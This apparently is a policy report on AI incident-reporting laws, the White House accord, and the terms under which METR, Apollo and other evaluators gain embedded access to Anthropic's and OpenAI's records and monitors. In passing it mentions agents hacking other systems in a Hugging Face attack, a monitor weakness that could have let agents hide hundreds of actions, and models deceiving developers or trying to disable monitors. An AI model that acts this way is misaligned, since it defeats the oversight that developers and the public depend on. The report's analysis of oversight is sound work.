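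California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, focuses on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers of the largest models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and a 72-hour reporting deadline. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

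| Duty | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create logs | Yes, automatically | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Keep records | Logs for at least six months | Documentation of the model and of serious incidents | Unredacted versions of published safety documents, for five years |
| Report incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
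| Let outsiders inspect | Authorities, on request | The Commission and experts it appoints | No routine inspection |

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. It is debatable whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The law covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, but the attack hurt nobody. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so lawyers could argue over whether the exception for tests applies.

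In a lawsuit, a court can order each side to hand over documents, including records that reporting rules do not cover. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI has publicly described far fewer incidents, though no court has yet tested Bonta's claim.

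### The September pledges and the White House accord

Developers have offered outsiders more access by agreement than these laws require. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

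Six days after the essay, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. But Anthropic said that many details were undecided, and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

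Anthropic pays Accenture for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. AI researchers set a stricter test in a public letter published the same day. As quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they say evaluators should not be owned or governed by leading AI companies, have other significant business with them, or take payment that depends on the findings. A fixed fee would meet the last condition. The condition about other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it makes money by helping companies deploy AI. It would fail if it earns much from installing Anthropic's models.

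On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers:

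1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

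The accord's third layer comes closest to an independent log, but an auditor can assess a monitoring system without holding its records. The reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers gives the public a right to see them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies themselves will meet to set standards. According to the text, lawmakers may eventually want to make these steps compulsory.

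### What METR asked for and what Anthropic gave it

The pledges soon ran into difficulty. Reuters' sources said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because the companies feared reports would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek the right to approve the full text of reports.

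METR published its own proposal on 14 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, METR said in October that assessors should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reports that this access includes the code for training models and the company's simulation tools. METR also proposed a broad survey of how a developer's models misbehave, and wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

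These requests complement each other. Private interviews can tell an assessor which runs staff are worried about, and access to the code lets the assessor check those concerns. If the developer can hide its redactions, readers won't know which conclusions rest on evidence they cannot see.

The next day, Anthropic announced terms that met much of the proposal. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues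 working on the same risks.

An embedded team can look for relevant information itself, which is a large change from METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic supplied a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR could ask for more, but it depended on Anthropic to know what was relevant.

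Two CNA articles describe one limit on METR's access differently. The longer article says that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the model's internal design) are off limits. The shorter one, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists the same categories as material Anthropic can redact from reports. If METR can read the material but not publish it, the limit affects only METR's readers, but if it cannot read the material at all, it may not know what it has missed. A record of an agent's actions could count as customer data if the agent was handling a customer's data.

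Anthropic has not offered these terms to everyone. It plans three tiers, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator can dispute |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

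SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has first-tier access, which it is using to check the part of Anthropic's August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Its publications need Anthropic's approval, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase "without editorial control". Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after the review.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for this work, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to stay, which would keep it below the top score for auditor independence in the protocol described earlier.

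A more practical objection is that the team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks, to which Anthropic compares itself, have teams of resident examiners. At ten minutes per transcript, six people working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 130 years to read the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's search flagged. METR will have to sample the records or use AI models to read them, as its researchers did at OpenAI in August.

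### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception
- Transluce, which studies how to evaluate models
- Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings

OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcement at length on his blog, thezvi, and notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge.

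Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will place six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An independent log would help most in checking the third claim. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive code, datasets and results from training runs, along with the models' reasoning where available.

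METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It can sample transcripts from training and testing, saved versions of the model, and the records of OpenAI's misalignment monitors. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. Here is how the access compares with METR's at Anthropic:

| Assessor | Records | Contact with staff | Duration | Publication |
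|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as the risk teams see them | Staff encouraged to share information | Not given | No veto, and METR can dispute redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected training records, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Not given | Not given | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
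| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and results | Researchers who can provide context | Six weeks, then perhaps eight more in 2027 | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Not given | Some findings |

METR's policy on payment applies at both companies. It is unclear who pays the other three. Goodfire is the least like an auditor, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

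The accord's third layer is an outside assessment of whether the company's monitoring works, and the agreements only partly provide it. Apollo will examine whether monitors could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. METR's proposed assessment of the monitors themselves still depends on agreement about its scope, which OpenAI intends to be broader than that of an earlier assessment.

Even if OpenAI's agreements had been in force in June, they might not have covered its most questionable decision before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff let an evaluation continue after an alert had led them to the agents' message board. According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed.

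### Do the terms support the developers or their critics?

Developers reasonably fear losing trade secrets. An evaluator who sees how a leading model was trained could later join a competitor, and a published detail cannot be withdrawn. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having their staff observe evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, the way a company rewards a model in training might be valuable to its rivals and also explain why the model cheats.

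But trade secrets alone don't explain why OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Anthropic's. Anthropic has similar secrets to protect, yet it accepted terms that gave METR broad access and limited redactions to a few categories. It may regret this, since the arrangement is new and nobody has seen how the two sides would handle a serious dispute.

Security is a better reason to control outside reviewers' equipment than to limit what they may see. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The researchers had deep access to code and documentation and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used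 to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't checked the fixes.

The publication terms of that exercise were much worse. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. In October, OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions, and called redacting confidential information its standard practice. The July terms fell short of the practice OpenAI later described, though METR and Redwood expected more openness in future.

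Apollo's agreement is an improvement. It lets OpenAI withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but not because a finding is unfavourable. It also lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But OpenAI decides which reason applies, and readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. If Apollo concluded that a model tried to disable a monitor and OpenAI redacted the transcript, Apollo could still publish the conclusion and say that evidence is missing, but readers would have to trust Apollo instead of judging the transcript themselves.

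Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The objection is fair as to the scope and choice of staff, but too strong if it implies that OpenAI controls the conclusions. Apollo reaches its own conclusions, and METR chooses what to look for within the run it is given.

The restrictions on talking to employees are harder to defend. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI decides which of them to authorise. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report by NPR. Employees therefore can't raise a problem with Apollo discreetly. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.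 Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which gives the company a reason not to refuse lightly.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show whether staff knew about an incident missing from the company's report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

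Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said it fired them for improperly sharing information during outside work on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The three have a dispute with their former employer, but it is easy to check their main point, that OpenAI employees can use Slack and speak to colleagues without permission and Apollo's researchers cannot.

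OpenAI's other defence is that embedded assessment has no standards yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships and help establish good practice. Agreed standards are indeed lacking, as Anthropic also said in September. But OpenAI signed its agreements a month after METR published detailed proposals and Anthropic announced broader terms, so it had examples to follow. The lack of a standard also favours whoever writes the contract. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even when nobody says so.

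### No continuous feed

None of the announced arrangements gives an outsider a continuous automatic feed of what a developer's agents do. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest, because its staff can look at internal records without requesting each one. But Anthropic makes and holds those records, so if it ended the arrangement, METR would have no copy to compare with the company's next report. At OpenAI, METR can sample the monitoring records of a single training run, and Apollo's access is limited to agreed models and periods.

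Sending full transcripts could expose customers' data and trade secrets, a serious objection that doesn't apply to sending hashes. Anthropic or OpenAI could deposit the latest hash of its internal agents' logs with METR every hour, which would reveal later changes to the logs without disclosing their contents. Neither company has announced that it does this.
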